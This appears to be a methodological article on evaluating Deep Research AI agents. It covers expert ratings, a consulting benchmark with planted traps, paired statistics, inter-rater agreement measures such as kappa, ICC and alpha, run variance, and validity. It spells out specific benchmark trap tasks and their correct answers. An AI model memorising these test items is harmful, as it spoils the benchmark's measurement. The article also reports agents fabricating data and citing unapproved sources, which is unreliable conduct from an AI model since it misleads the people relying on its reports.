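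To find out how bad the losses were, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5's losing work. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% "catastrophic". In another 23%, the second expert thought the model's work was better than the professional's. Most of the remaining ratings, just under half of the total, were for work that was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. A win rate counts all of these equally as losses, so an evaluator who uses comparisons should also have someone rate at least a sample of the losing reports on a scale that describes each level.

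### A consulting test with planted errors

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) combines binary checks with graded ratings on 70 management consulting tasks. Each task came with two to four files, such as spreadsheets and PDFs. Specialists wrote the tasks, and a consultant with more than 15 years of experience vetted them. The tasks fall into five classes, renamed here in plain language.

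| Class | Tasks | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Limited sources | 13 | Use only the approved sources |
| Noisy files | 18 | Find a buried detail in files that are mostly irrelevant |
| Strict structure | 18 | Follow a complicated output format exactly |
| Hidden steps | 13 | Work out quantities that the files don't give directly |
| Costly small errors | 8 | Avoid a small mistake that would reverse the recommendation |

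Many of the files contain planted errors or misleading figures. In one noisy-files task, a call centre takes 6.8 minutes per call, and a slide gives 5.5 minutes as the figure for the best companies. A footnote in the policy document corrects this to 6.2 minutes, because the slide's figure leaves out training, coaching and complex calls. An agent that misses the footnote reports a gap of 1.3 minutes instead of 0.6 minutes.

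In another task, the agent must decide whether a clothing company should sign a fixed shipping contract or pay market rates for 4,500 containers. The contract costs $9.9 million. The market option costs $4.95 million plus 8,100 tons of fuel. A policy file lists a placeholder fuel price of $400 a ton, with an instruction to look up the current price. The market option costs $8.19 million at $400 a ton but $9.97 million at $620, which would make the contract cheaper.

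This is a good trap because a careless agent confidently makes an expensive mistake, but the break-even price is too close to the market price. The market option and the contract cost the same when fuel is about $611 a ton, and Asthana and colleagues put the mid-2026 price at around $600 to $650. On a day when fuel costs $605, the market option is correct, but the answer key lists the contract. The evaluator could record the price on the day of each run or choose numbers further from the break-even point.

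An answer key can also contain ordinary mistakes. In a task on manufacturing costs, the agent must notice that 7 of the reported 110 rupees per unit aren't production costs. The remaining 103 rupees times 1.5 million units is 15.45 crore rupees (a crore is 10 million), but the key lists 154.5 crore. Unless the volume is a misprint, an agent that converted the units correctly would fail the checks on annual cost.

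#### Two layers of scoring

Each report was scored on an average of 14.9 binary checks. A former consultant also rated it from 0 to 3 on five criteria: accuracy of the data, quality of the analysis, relevance, correct execution of calculations and other operations, and format. A 0 means absent or seriously flawed, 1 poor, 2 adequate and 3 excellent. Every point on the scale has a description, but some descriptions leave gaps. For execution, results off by 10% or more get a 1 and errors under 5% get a 2, so an error of 7% fits neither.

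Only one expert rated each report, and a second expert reviewed whether the rating was defensible. The reviewer recalculated the final answer, checked the planted trap and opened the cited sources, and could then confirm the entry, correct it or send it back. This review can catch clear mistakes, but it can't show how far two independent ratings would have differed, because the reviewer had already seen the first expert's scores and reasons.

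The combined score gives half the weight to each layer:

Combined score = 0.5 × checks passed (%) + 0.5 × (mean rating ÷ 3) × 100

A report that passes 80% of its checks and has a mean rating of 2 gets 40 points from the checks and 33.3 from the ratings, for a combined score of 73.3. If any of the five criteria is rated 0, the combined score becomes 0.

The study also has an acceptance rule meant to identify work that a consultant could use. A report must pass at least 80% of the checks, have a mean rating of at least 2.5 and have no zeros. The report in the example fails because its mean rating is 2.

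An unacceptable report can have a higher combined score than an acceptable one. For example, a report that passes every check and has ratings of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 scores 90, but its mean rating of 2.4 is too low for acceptance. A report that passes 80% of the checks and has ratings of 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 scores 83.3 and is acceptable, with a mean rating of 2.6.

The ban on zeros has no effect on acceptance. A report with a zero can average at most 2.4 (four 3s and a 0), which is already below the 2.5 threshold. Asthana and colleagues noticed that the ban never rejected a report by itself and kept it as a safeguard for future data, but it could not change a future result unless they lowered the threshold. The zero rule does make a large difference to the combined score.

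With several reviewers, the evaluator also has to decide when to apply such a rule. Suppose two of three reviewers give the example report a 2 on every criterion, and the third does the same except for a 0 on accuracy. If the evaluator calculates a score for each reviewer first, the scores are 73.3, 73.3 and 0, which average 48.9. Averaging the ratings first turns the 0 into 1.33 and gives a score of 71.1. If a zero from any reviewer is enough to trigger the rule, the score is 0. The evaluator should choose the rule before seeing the results and, whichever rule is chosen, check the report again when a single reviewer gives a zero.

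The graded items on the specimen sheet for the heat pump question run from 1 to 5, so the evaluator converts their mean to a scale from 0 to 100 by subtracting 1, dividing by 4 and multiplying by 100. Dividing the mean by 5 instead, without subtracting 1, would give the worst possible report 20 points.

#### What the results show

Asthana and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, the deep research version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.6 with web search. The three agents each wrote one report per task, for a combined total of 210 reports.

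| Summary | o3 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 61.4 | 52.6 | 38.5 |
| Combined score without the zero rule | 61.5 | 57.2 | 50.2 |
| Accepted reports | 11 (15.7%) | 9 (12.9%) | 9 (12.9%) |
| Mean rating, 0 to 3 | 1.89 | 1.68 | 1.55 |
| Checks passed | 60.2% | 58.2% | 48.6% |
| Reports with at least one zero | 7 | 21 | 29 |
| Zeros in total | 35 | 74 | 62 |
| Tasks with the best combined score (ties shared) | 24.8 | 26.3 | 18.8 |

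All three agents did poorly at producing usable reports. For 45 of the 70 tasks, none of them produced an acceptable report, and all three never succeeded on the same task. The study can't show which agent is most likely to produce an acceptable report, since 11 and 9 acceptances are almost the same.

o3 ranks clearly first on the combined score, but Gemini had the best score on slightly more tasks and passed every check most often, on 14.3% of tasks. A user who can run several agents and keep the best report might prefer Gemini, while someone who relies on a single report might prefer o3 because it had fewer severe failures.

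About half of o3's lead over Claude comes from the zero rule. Claude had a zero on 29 reports, often for made-up or seriously wrong data, and the rule reduced the total score of each to zero. Without the rule, the gap shrinks from 22.9 points to 11.3. The order stays the same, as it does under four other ways of weighting the checks and ratings.

o3 received exactly seven zeros on each of the five criteria, or 35 in total. Only seven of its reports had any zeros, so each of those seven must have scored zero on every criterion. The other 63 had none. Asthana and colleagues describe o3 as failing evenly rather than catastrophically, but these scores show that it usually did reasonable work and occasionally produced nothing of value.

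Results by class vary even more:

| Class | o3 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited sources | 55.5 | 47.3 | 38.1 |
| Noisy files | 71.6 | 61.7 | 36.3 |
| Strict structure | 59.1 | 68.0 | 12.8 |
| Hidden steps | 46.7 | 19.5 | 65.0 |
| Costly small errors | 77.1 | 59.7 | 50.3 |

Claude was best at hidden steps and far behind on strict structure. With 8 to 18 tasks per class, a few failed reports can move these averages a long way. (Claude's column averages 37.5 across all tasks instead of the reported 38.5, so at least one figure is probably slightly off.)

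The written reasons give some idea of what went wrong. A language model sorted them by type of failure and found made-up data in 48 of Claude's reports, compared with 17 for o3 and 16 for Gemini. It also found 27 cases in which Claude hadn't read the files, compared with 3 for o3 and 4 for Gemini. These counts are rough, because a simpler program that sorted the same reasons often chose different labels. In one task about delivery riders in India, which was limited to approved sources, Claude cited a Chinese electronics datasheet and two programming questions on Stack Overflow. All three links worked, so a test for dead links would have missed the problem.

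The Claude entry was a model with a search tool, not Anthropic's Research product, and the unread files may partly reflect that setup. All three models are also out of date. *DRBench Pro* tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, and both companies have released stronger models since. The study is now most useful as an example of how to build and score such a test. (A few passages in the paper still put Claude first, which contradicts the tables for all 70 tasks.)

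### Is the difference between two agents real?

When agents answer the same questions, the evaluator should compare them question by question. Some questions are much harder than others, and this variation can hide a consistent difference. Here are invented scores for two agents:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90 | 70 | 55 | 40 | 80 | 25 | 60 |
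| Agent B | 82 | 66 | 45 | 36 | 70 | 19 | 53 |
| Difference | 8 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 7 |

A scores higher on every question, by 4 to 10 points. The standard error measures how uncertain an average is, and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions. For the differences, it is 2.8 ÷ √6, or 1.1 points. The 95% interval for A's average advantage runs from about 4 to 10 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

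If the evaluator ignored the pairing and treated the scores as coming from two unrelated sets of questions, the standard error would be 14 points. The interval would run from -24 to 38, so it wouldn't show which agent is better. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends reporting the difference between each pair of models, with its standard error, along with the scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) adds that a single error bar per model on a leaderboard generally can't replace an interval for each pair of models.

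For yes-or-no outcomes such as acceptance, only the tasks on which the agents differ help to compare them. In the consulting study, o3 and Claude both produced acceptable reports on one task, and neither did on 51. Of the other 18, only o3 succeeded on 10 and only Claude on 8. McNemar's test compares this split with flips of a fair coin, which would split at least this unevenly about 81% of the time, so there is no sign of a difference between the agents.

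The same reasoning applies to side-by-side comparisons. Evaluators preferred the final version of Step-DeepResearch in 30 comparisons and a version without an extra stage of training in 21. The team takes this as evidence that the training helped, and it may have. But if evaluators were equally likely to prefer either version, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time.

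Combined scores contain more information than acceptance, so a test on them can detect smaller differences. Asthana and colleagues used a paired rank-based test and corrected for multiple comparisons. The 22.9-point difference between o3 and Claude was statistically significant (p = 0.001), as was the difference in their mean ratings, which the zero rule doesn't affect. The 8.9-point difference between o3 and Gemini was not statistically significant.

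The bootstrap is useful when scores have an awkward distribution, such as one with many zeros. Thousands of times, a program draws a new set of questions at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and calculates the average difference. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval. Yao and colleagues resampled reports in this way and got an interval from -0.04 to 0.90 for the package's effect on expert ratings. This interval is better evidence of uncertainty than the 0.67-point disagreement between their experts, because part of that disagreement cancels out over 21 reports.

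Bootstrap intervals also work for Elo ratings, the chess system that turns wins and losses into one number per player. *WorkFactory* (2026), which used a model judge for the comparisons, rates its best model 1612, with an interval from 1594 to 1631, and its weakest 661, with an interval from 363 to 792. The weakest model's interval may be so wide because losing nearly every comparison shows that a model is weak but not how weak.

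If four scenarios use the same two rebate pages, an agent that misses one page may fail all four, so counting the results as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. The evaluator can instead calculate clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* describes, or resample whole groups of related questions. GDPval's nine comparisons per task are also related, so they shouldn't be counted as nine independent results.

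#### Why one run isn't enough

An agent can produce different reports from the same request, partly because search engine results change. *DR Tulu* (2025) found that repeating a query almost immediately returned noticeably different results, and the difference was larger after a week. With different results, the agent may open different pages and reach another conclusion.

The model's output also varies between runs. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), research agents analysed the same data several times. With three of the models, two runs reached opposite conclusions in 12 to 20% of cases, depending on the model. The usual fix is to set the temperature to 0, which is supposed to make a model's output repeatable, but *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which collected 60,000 agent runs, still found variation at that setting. According to the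 paper, a gain of 3 percentage points on a single run could be pure chance.

Small improvements take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation for a test with 500 coding tasks: detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. Deep Research tests usually have far fewer questions, and their runs cost more. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), the researchers ran ordinary agents 64 times per question but OpenAI's o4-mini deep research only 8 times because of the cost.

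Large differences are easier to establish. *TaxoBench* (2026) ran every model three times on a test of finding and organising research papers. The scores varied more when the models searched for the papers themselves than when they received a fixed set, but the same models stayed near the top and bottom. The consulting study has just one run per task. Its count of o3's unread-file failures fell from 20 in an earlier version to 3, which the study attributes to variation between runs.

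Expert hours are limited, so the evaluator has to choose between more questions, more runs and more reviewers per report. As an invented example, suppose the score difference between two agents has a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, 15 across runs and 10 across reviewers. The calculation assumes that reviewers' errors are independent. Each plan below uses 210 sheets per agent.

| Plan | Standard error of the difference |
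|---|---|
| 70 questions, 1 run, 3 reviewers per report | 3.1 points |
| 70 questions, 3 runs, 1 reviewer per report | 2.7 points |
| 210 questions, 1 run, 1 reviewer per report | 1.9 points |

The first figure is the square root of 20²/70 (questions) + 15²/70 (runs) + 10²/210 (sheets). Adding questions helps most because each new question also adds a run and a rating. But good failure scenarios take a long time to write. Also, with one reviewer per report, nobody can tell how much the scores depend on that person.

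A sensible compromise is to have one expert rate most reports and three experts rate a random sample. Since reports are easy to produce, the evaluator can also run each question several times and apply the simplest binary checks, such as whether the $2,000 rebate appears, to every run. The experts then need to read only one or two reports per question in full.

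## Do expert reviewers agree with one another?

When several experts rate the same sample of reports, the evaluator can check how much a score depends on who gave it. Published results range from perfect agreement to none. Both the reviewers and the way agreement is calculated contribute to this range, so working through a small example by hand is helpful.

### Six reports, two reviewers

Suppose reviewers A and B rate six reports on item 6 of the specimen sheet, which covers how a report handles the two rebate figures. The ratings are invented.

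| Report | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Reviewer B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Squared difference | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The reviewers give the same rating to three of the six reports, so percentage agreement is 50%, and their ratings are within one point of each other on all six. Neither figure accounts for agreement by chance. Two reviewers who each said "yes" to 90% of reports at random would agree 82% of the time.

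Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance. Given how often A and B use each rating, chance alone would produce 8 matches in 36, or 22%. Kappa is therefore (0.50 − 0.22) ÷ (1 − 0.22), or 0.36. It is this low because plain kappa counts a 3 against a 4 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5.

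Weighted kappa penalises large gaps more than small ones, usually by squaring the difference between the two ratings. The average squared difference in the table is 0.5. Pairing every rating from A with every rating from B gives an average squared difference of 2.83, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.5/2.83, or 0.82.

Krippendorff's alpha is also 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Here, the expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two of the 12 ratings, pooled as if the reviewers were interchangeable. That average is 2.95, which gives an alpha of 0.83.

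The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the reports. Of the total variance of 1.65, 1.40 comes from those differences, 0.10 from A being more lenient than B, and 0.15 from everything else. The ICC for a single reviewer is therefore 1.40/1.65, or 0.85. Averaging two reviewers' ratings halves the last two components, which raises the ICC to 1.40/1.525, or 0.92.

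| Measure | When it fits | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Binary checks, next to a measure that allows for chance | 50% |
| Kappa | Binary checks and unordered labels; Fleiss' version takes more than two reviewers | 0.36 |
| Weighted kappa | Graded items with two reviewers | 0.82 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Labels or graded items, any number of reviewers, missing ratings | 0.83 |
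| ICC for one reviewer | Graded items, if most reports will have only one reviewer | 0.85 |
| ICC for the mean | Graded items, if each score is an average over reviewers | 0.92 |

An agreement figure means little unless evaluators name the measure and the number of reviewers, and many don't. *Agreement is overrated* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) reviewed 135 papers in which people evaluated computer-generated text. Only 24 reported agreement, and nine of those used a measure that didn't suit the data. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) covers the assumptions behind the common measures in more detail.

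Standards for acceptable agreement also differ. Krippendorff advised discarding data with agreement below 0.67 and considered only 0.8 or higher good, whereas on the popular Landis and Koch scale, anything above 0.4 is "moderate" and anything above 0.6 is "substantial".

### Agreement on Deep Research reports

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) has the largest set of human judgements on Deep Research reports. Three experts from a pool of 16 compared each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Any two of them picked the same report 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Guessing between two options would produce about 50% agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.714 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.43. It was 0.50 for law and regulation, 0.37 for daily life, and 0.35 for the arts.

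Other figures are similar. Experts agreed on 68.4% of comparisons in *DeepResearch Bench* (2025). In *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reports that involve images, two reviewers who didn't know which agent wrote each report agreed on 13 of 20 pairs (65%). Kappa was still slightly higher, at 0.47, because reviewers could also choose "tie", which makes chance agreement less likely. The benchmark's original study reported 69.8% agreement between reviewers, but nobody can recompute that figure because the individual votes are gone.

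All of these are overall preferences, and experts seem to agree more on narrower tasks. The two reviewers in *MMDeepResearch-Bench* also assessed 48 separate judgements about images and reached a weighted kappa of 0.89. In *Mind2Report* (2026), a study of an agent for commercial reports, experts marking key points reached an alpha of 0.82. The measures differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The consulting benchmark provides no measure of agreement because only one expert rated each report independently.

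### Three medical studies, from 0.80 to zero

Three groups of doctors rated answers to patients' questions and got very different results. *Evaluating DeepResearch and DeepThink in anterior cruciate ligament surgery patient education* (Gültekin, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT with Deep Research switched on to a DeepSeek mode that can also search the web. *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* (Kremer, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary chatbots and Google Search. *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness* (Vossen, Baraliakos and Polyzou, 2026) also tested ordinary chatbots, on pregnancy and family planning for women with rheumatic diseases.

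| | Knee surgery | Connective tissue disease | Reproductive counselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | ChatGPT with Deep Research, DeepSeek with DeepThink | Three chatbots, Google Search | Four chatbots |
| Raters | 2 surgeons | 5 rheumatologists | 10 rheumatologists |
| Questions | 10 | 80 | 54 |
| Scale | 1 to 4 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Reported agreement | ICC 0.80 | ICC 0.109 for one rater, 0.379 for the mean of five | Fleiss' kappa −0.04 to 0.06, ICC 0.26 to 0.69 |

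The last two studies found more similar levels of agreement than their figures suggest. Each ICC that Vossen and colleagues report equals 1 minus the reciprocal of the F value beside it, the formula for the mean of all ten raters. Converted to a single rater, the ICCs range from 0.03 to 0.18, which includes the 0.109 in the connective tissue study. The kappas are even lower because Fleiss' kappa treats a 4 from one rater and a 5 from another as complete disagreement.

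The 0.80 also needs some caution, because Gültekin and colleagues don't state whether it applies to one surgeon or to the mean of two. When the surgeons rated the same answers again a week later, their agreement with their own earlier ratings was only 0.62 and 0.67, and it would be odd for people to agree with a colleague more than with themselves. If 0.80 is for the mean, the figure for one surgeon is 0.67, which is in line with their agreement with themselves. The paper's ICC of 0.85 for consistency can't be right, because every answer had a mean consistency score of exactly 4 out of 4, and ratings with no variation have no ICC.

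Even with these corrections, the surgeons agreed far more than the rheumatologists. One likely reason is that the systems they rated differed more. ChatGPT and DeepSeek scored almost a point apart on both clarity and completeness, on a three-point scale. In the connective tissue study, average scores for medical correctness all fell between 1.23 and 1.98 on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (inadequate).

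The spread matters because the ICC compares reviewers' errors with the differences between reports. In the worked example, if the variation between reports were 0.10 instead of 1.40, the ICC would fall to 0.10/0.35, or 0.29, even if the two reviewers made the same errors.

Preparation differed too. Kremer and colleagues gave their raters no training, and the ratings covered broad qualities such as empathy. In a separate part of the same study, two people marked whether clinical guidelines answered each patient question fully, partly or not at all, and their weighted kappa was 0.87.

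Neither design closely resembles rating a full Deep Research report. Even the knee study used short patient questions and answers without citations, so the surgeons had no links to check.

### How many reviewers would be enough?

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability of one rater:

Reliability of the mean = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater and k the number of raters. For the five rheumatologists, this gives 5 × 0.109 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.109), or 0.38, which matches the reported ICC. Solving for k shows how many raters it would take to reach 0.8:

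k = 0.8 × (1 − 0.109) ÷ (0.109 × (1 − 0.8)) = 32.7

Each answer would therefore need ratings from about 33 rheumatologists. The 95% interval for single-rater reliability is 0.091 to 0.129, which corresponds to between 28 and 40 raters. If single-rater reliability were 0.5, four raters would be enough. Improving the item is usually much cheaper than hiring another 28 specialists.

*DRBench Pro* used three reviewers. If one reviewer's ratings had a reliability of 0.4, the average of three would have a reliability of 0.67. This calculation assumes that the extra reviewers resemble the first and make independent errors, so averaging won't remove a bias they all share.

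### When nearly every rating is high

Agreement measures are unreliable when almost every answer gets the top score. In *LLMs in Medical Education for Autism Caregivers* (Akhund, Alsaleh and colleagues, 2026), three experts rated the accuracy of ordinary chatbots, with web search off, on a three-point scale. Gemini's single-rater ICC was a perfect 1.000, but all three experts gave 23 of its 24 answers a 3, so the result depends on the one answer they all gave a 2.

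If one of them had given that answer a 3, the ICC would have dropped to 0.50. If two had, it would have been 0. In all three cases, the experts agree completely on the other 23 answers. Akhund and colleagues mention the ceiling effect but still label the agreement "excellent" in their table.

Kappa can also be near zero when reviewers agree on most reports, if nearly all their ratings fall in one category. Suppose two reviewers apply a binary check to 100 reports. Both say "yes" to 90, and each says "no" to a different five. Percentage agreement is 90%. Each reviewer says "yes" 95% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 90.5%, and kappa is −0.05. Gwet's AC1, designed for such cases, treats chance agreement as low when ratings cluster. Here it estimates chance agreement at 9.5% and gives a score of 0.89.

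I wouldn't call either figure wrong. The reviewers rarely conflict, but they haven't shown that they can identify the same bad report. An evaluator looking for failures needs to know that, so any coefficient should appear next to the full table of counts.

The choice of measure mattered less in Babic, Umihanic and colleagues (2026), *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma*. Four oncologists rated how well treatment plans from ordinary chatbots matched a hospital board's decisions for 151 patients. Depending on the chatbot, 79% to 94% of the ratings were in the upper half of a four-point scale. Gwet's AC2, the weighted version of AC1, was 0.70 and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.63. The paper describes agreement as high, but the alpha is below Krippendorff's own threshold for acceptable data. The paper also reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.76, but that measures whether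 ratings rise and fall together, so a reviewer who is always one point stricter doesn't lower it.

### Why reviewers disagree

The most detailed breakdown of expert disagreement comes from a study of ordinary chatbots. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians, who checked AI answers to health questions against 34 criteria. For most answers, two physicians judged each criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

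Differences between the criteria explained less than 7% of the disagreement between reviewers. Criteria that called for a value judgement produced more disagreement, but this explained only about 1% of the total. These were consensus criteria, so the worst wording had probably already been removed, and vague items may well matter more on a new rating sheet. A sign of a vague item is that reviewers who agree on the other items agree much less on that one.

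In HealthBench, physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the user's question lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Where the medical evidence itself was uncertain, the rate was practically unchanged at 13.4%. A heat pump request that leaves out the size of the house can cause the same problem as a medical question that lacks context, because one reviewer will picture a bungalow and another a large family home. The evaluator can put such facts on the rating sheet.

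Some reviewers are stricter than others. In the worked example, B's average is half a point below A's. In HealthBench, strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation, perhaps because a yes-or-no answer leaves less room for personal style than a five-point scale. The reproductive counselling study suggests a larger effect. Vossen and colleagues report Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely judges' rankings agree. They interpret values of up to 0.55 as moderate agreement. But their test has nine degrees of freedom, which is what ranking ten experts would give, whereas ranking 54 answers would give 53. The calculation must therefore have ranked the experts by how high they scored each answer. A W of 0.55 then means that largely the same experts were generous from one answer to the next.

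Experience can also affect how strictly people rate. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), beginners rated a tool for explaining an image model higher than experts did on all seven measures.

Unequal effort is harder to detect. A reviewer who opens six links will find errors that a reviewer who opens one will miss, and their scores then seem to reflect a difference of opinion. The evaluator can ask reviewers to note which sources they opened, then show both of them the disputed passage. If they now agree, they differed in effort, and giving reviewers a fixed list of sources to check should help.

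The remaining disagreement may reflect real differences between experts. The oncologists in the melanoma study came from three hospitals, and they disagreed mainly about plans that included immunotherapy or other systemic drugs. Those from hospitals with limited access to the drugs rated such plans as less applicable. More training wouldn't have changed those ratings, and it shouldn't have. The scale could have been clearer if reviewers had rated separately whether the plan was medically right and whether their hospital could carry it out.

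Most of the disagreement between physicians in HealthBench remains unexplained. No physician judged the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas can't separate stable personal views from random variation in each physician's judgement.

### Should evaluators try to remove disagreement?

Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018) argue in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* that some disagreement among evaluators will always remain, because people differ in ways that no instructions can remove. They warn that focusing only on reducing disagreement could reward text that is less like natural human language. Rating sheets for reports carry a similar risk. If reviewers can't agree on depth of analysis, having them count subheadings instead would raise agreement, but the item would no longer measure depth.

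In the 2019 paper, Amidei and colleagues describe a pilot study in which judges still differed after several rounds of discussion and revised guidelines. They recommend reporting correlation as well as agreement, since a strict judge and a lenient one may put texts in the same order. Reviewers A and B have a correlation of 0.94. If B always gave exactly one point less than A, the correlation would be 1, even though they would never give the same score. Such scores would be fine for ranking agents, but the choice of reviewer would still decide which reports clear a fixed pass mark.

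Other papers go further and argue for keeping the disagreement in the results. *We need to consider disagreement in evaluation* points out that many questions have more than one correct answer, and attributes disagreement to the annotator, the data and the context. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) treats experts' disagreements about business ideas as a lasting feature of such judgements.

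A developer has to decide whether the new version is better than the old one, and a score doesn't help with that if another panel would reverse it. The HealthBench result also suggests that not every disagreement is a considered difference of opinion, because reviewers disagreed more when context was missing but not when there was genuine medical uncertainty. If reviewers give different answers to a yes-or-no check, such as whether the report gives the utility's rebate as $2,000, either someone made a mistake or the item is unclear.

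Experts can often disagree on individual comparisons and still produce a stable ranking of systems if the evaluation is large enough. *Ideation Arena* (2026) had 105 experts cast over 6,000 votes on AI-generated research ideas, not Deep Research reports. Two experts agreed on overall quality in only 56.8% of comparisons. Yet when the researchers repeatedly dropped a random half of the experts, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the full panel's ranking. The connective tissue study shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Its physicians agreed very little on single ratings, but they ranked Gemini first for 63% of the answers and Google Search last for 57%.

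A ranking based on 20 questions and three reviewers may not be this stable. The evaluator can test it by removing one reviewer at a time and recalculating the ranking. Removing the contested questions is a poorer solution. *DeepResearch Bench* left out tasks with a negative ICC from some of its comparisons with human judgement, which gives cleaner numbers but may exclude the questions on which experts hold different views.

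### Would a new panel reach the same result?

Researchers have tested this by repeating published evaluations with new people. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) summarises eight such repeats and compares them with earlier ones. All of them concern short generated texts such as summaries, and many of the raters were not experts.

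In one experiment, people rated questions and answers based on children's stories for readability, on a scale from 1 to 5. New raters in a repeat of the experiment were much stricter, and the three sets of scores fell from 4.95, 4.71 and 4.08 to 4.38, 3.85 and 3.14, though their order stayed the same. In another experiment, people rated how well rewritten sentences kept their meaning, on a scale from 0 to 100. The system with the highest score in the original experiment, 90, had the lowest in the repeat, 46.

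The most worrying result for evaluators of research reports comes from a fact-checking experiment in which two raters looked for errors in definitions of scientific terms and could use the internet to check them. Originally, both raters found an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the definitions from three systems. When the experiment was repeated, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the clear ranking had almost disappeared. *ReproHum #0033-05* (Florescu, 2025) reports this repeat, which also used subject experts for the definitions from medicine and physics, and concludes that such rankings are hard to reproduce when systems score close together. The yes-or-no format evidently didn't guarantee a stable result. Raters asked "Does this contain any errors?" have to decide what to check and how thoroughly, which they wouldn't if they were asked to check one named figure.

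In three years of repeat experiments, Belz and colleagues found that results tended to be more reproducible when evaluations had more raters or offered three or fewer possible answers. Comparisons between texts were somewhat more reproducible than direct ratings. The two least reproducible results came from asking people to count things, such as contradicted facts. These patterns come from a few dozen very different experiments, so they can't show that any one feature caused the improvement. But they are a good reason not to ask reviewers to count the unsupported claims in a long report.

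### What raises agreement

Giving reviewers practice and anchors is standard advice, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Akhund and colleagues described all three points of their item on respectful language about autism and gave raters examples beforehand. The single-rater ICC was between 0.64 and 0.91, much higher than the untrained rheumatologists' 0.109. The topics, raters and answers also differed, so training can't explain the whole difference. An evaluator could test anchors directly with little work by having half the reviewers rate ten reports with anchors and the other half rate the same reports without them, then comparing agreement in the two groups.

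*RankME* (2018) combined a continuous scale with relative judgements of several texts and got significantly more consistent ratings than traditional methods. Reviewers can apply the same idea by looking at all the reports on a question before they finalise their scores.

Adding reviewers makes the average rating more reliable, as the Spearman–Brown formula shows, although it doesn't make any two reviewers agree more. Adding questions makes an agent's overall score more reliable in a similar way, because each reviewer's independent errors partly cancel out. Adding questions doesn't cancel out differences in strictness, so the same reviewers still need to rate all the agents.

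## Do the ratings measure the quality of research?

Close agreement between reviewers doesn't show that a higher score means better research, so the evaluator needs other evidence for that.

### The argument behind a score

Psychologists once called a test valid for whatever its scores predicted. Later work added other kinds of validity, and in 1989 Samuel Messick combined them into one concept. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises this concept in a primer for people who test how well others use AI. In Messick's account, validity depends on how a score is interpreted and used, so the same score can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. The heat pump sheet might be good evidence of whether an agent notices conflicting rebates but poor evidence of which agent a law firm should buy.

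Messick named two main threats to validity. A test can leave out part of what it is meant to measure, as the heat pump sheet would if it had no item on running costs. Scores can also depend on something irrelevant, as when a tidy layout raises a rating for accuracy.

Both threats are easier to spot if the evaluator has written down what "quality of research" means. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which covers tests that try to make AI systems misbehave, borrows four levels of measurement from the social sciences: a loose concept, an explicit definition, an instrument and the scores. For the heat pump, the definition might be "gives the homeowner correct, current and sufficient grounds for a decision". Without a definition, the evaluator has nothing to check the items on the rating sheet against.

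A score then depends on four claims, and each can fail while the others hold.

| Claim | How it could fail for the heat pump | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| The questions and items cover the subject | Running costs matter more than the rebate, but no item covers them | Ask experts who haven't seen the sheet what a good report needs |
| Each item measures the quality it names | Clear prose raises the rating for evidence | Change one quality in a copy of a report and see which ratings move |
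| Higher scores go with better results for readers | Homeowners with the higher-rated report still budget for the wrong rebate | Give readers different reports and compare their decisions |
| The score suits the decision | A buyer reads a score on trap questions as the success rate in everyday use | Test a sample of the buyer's own requests |

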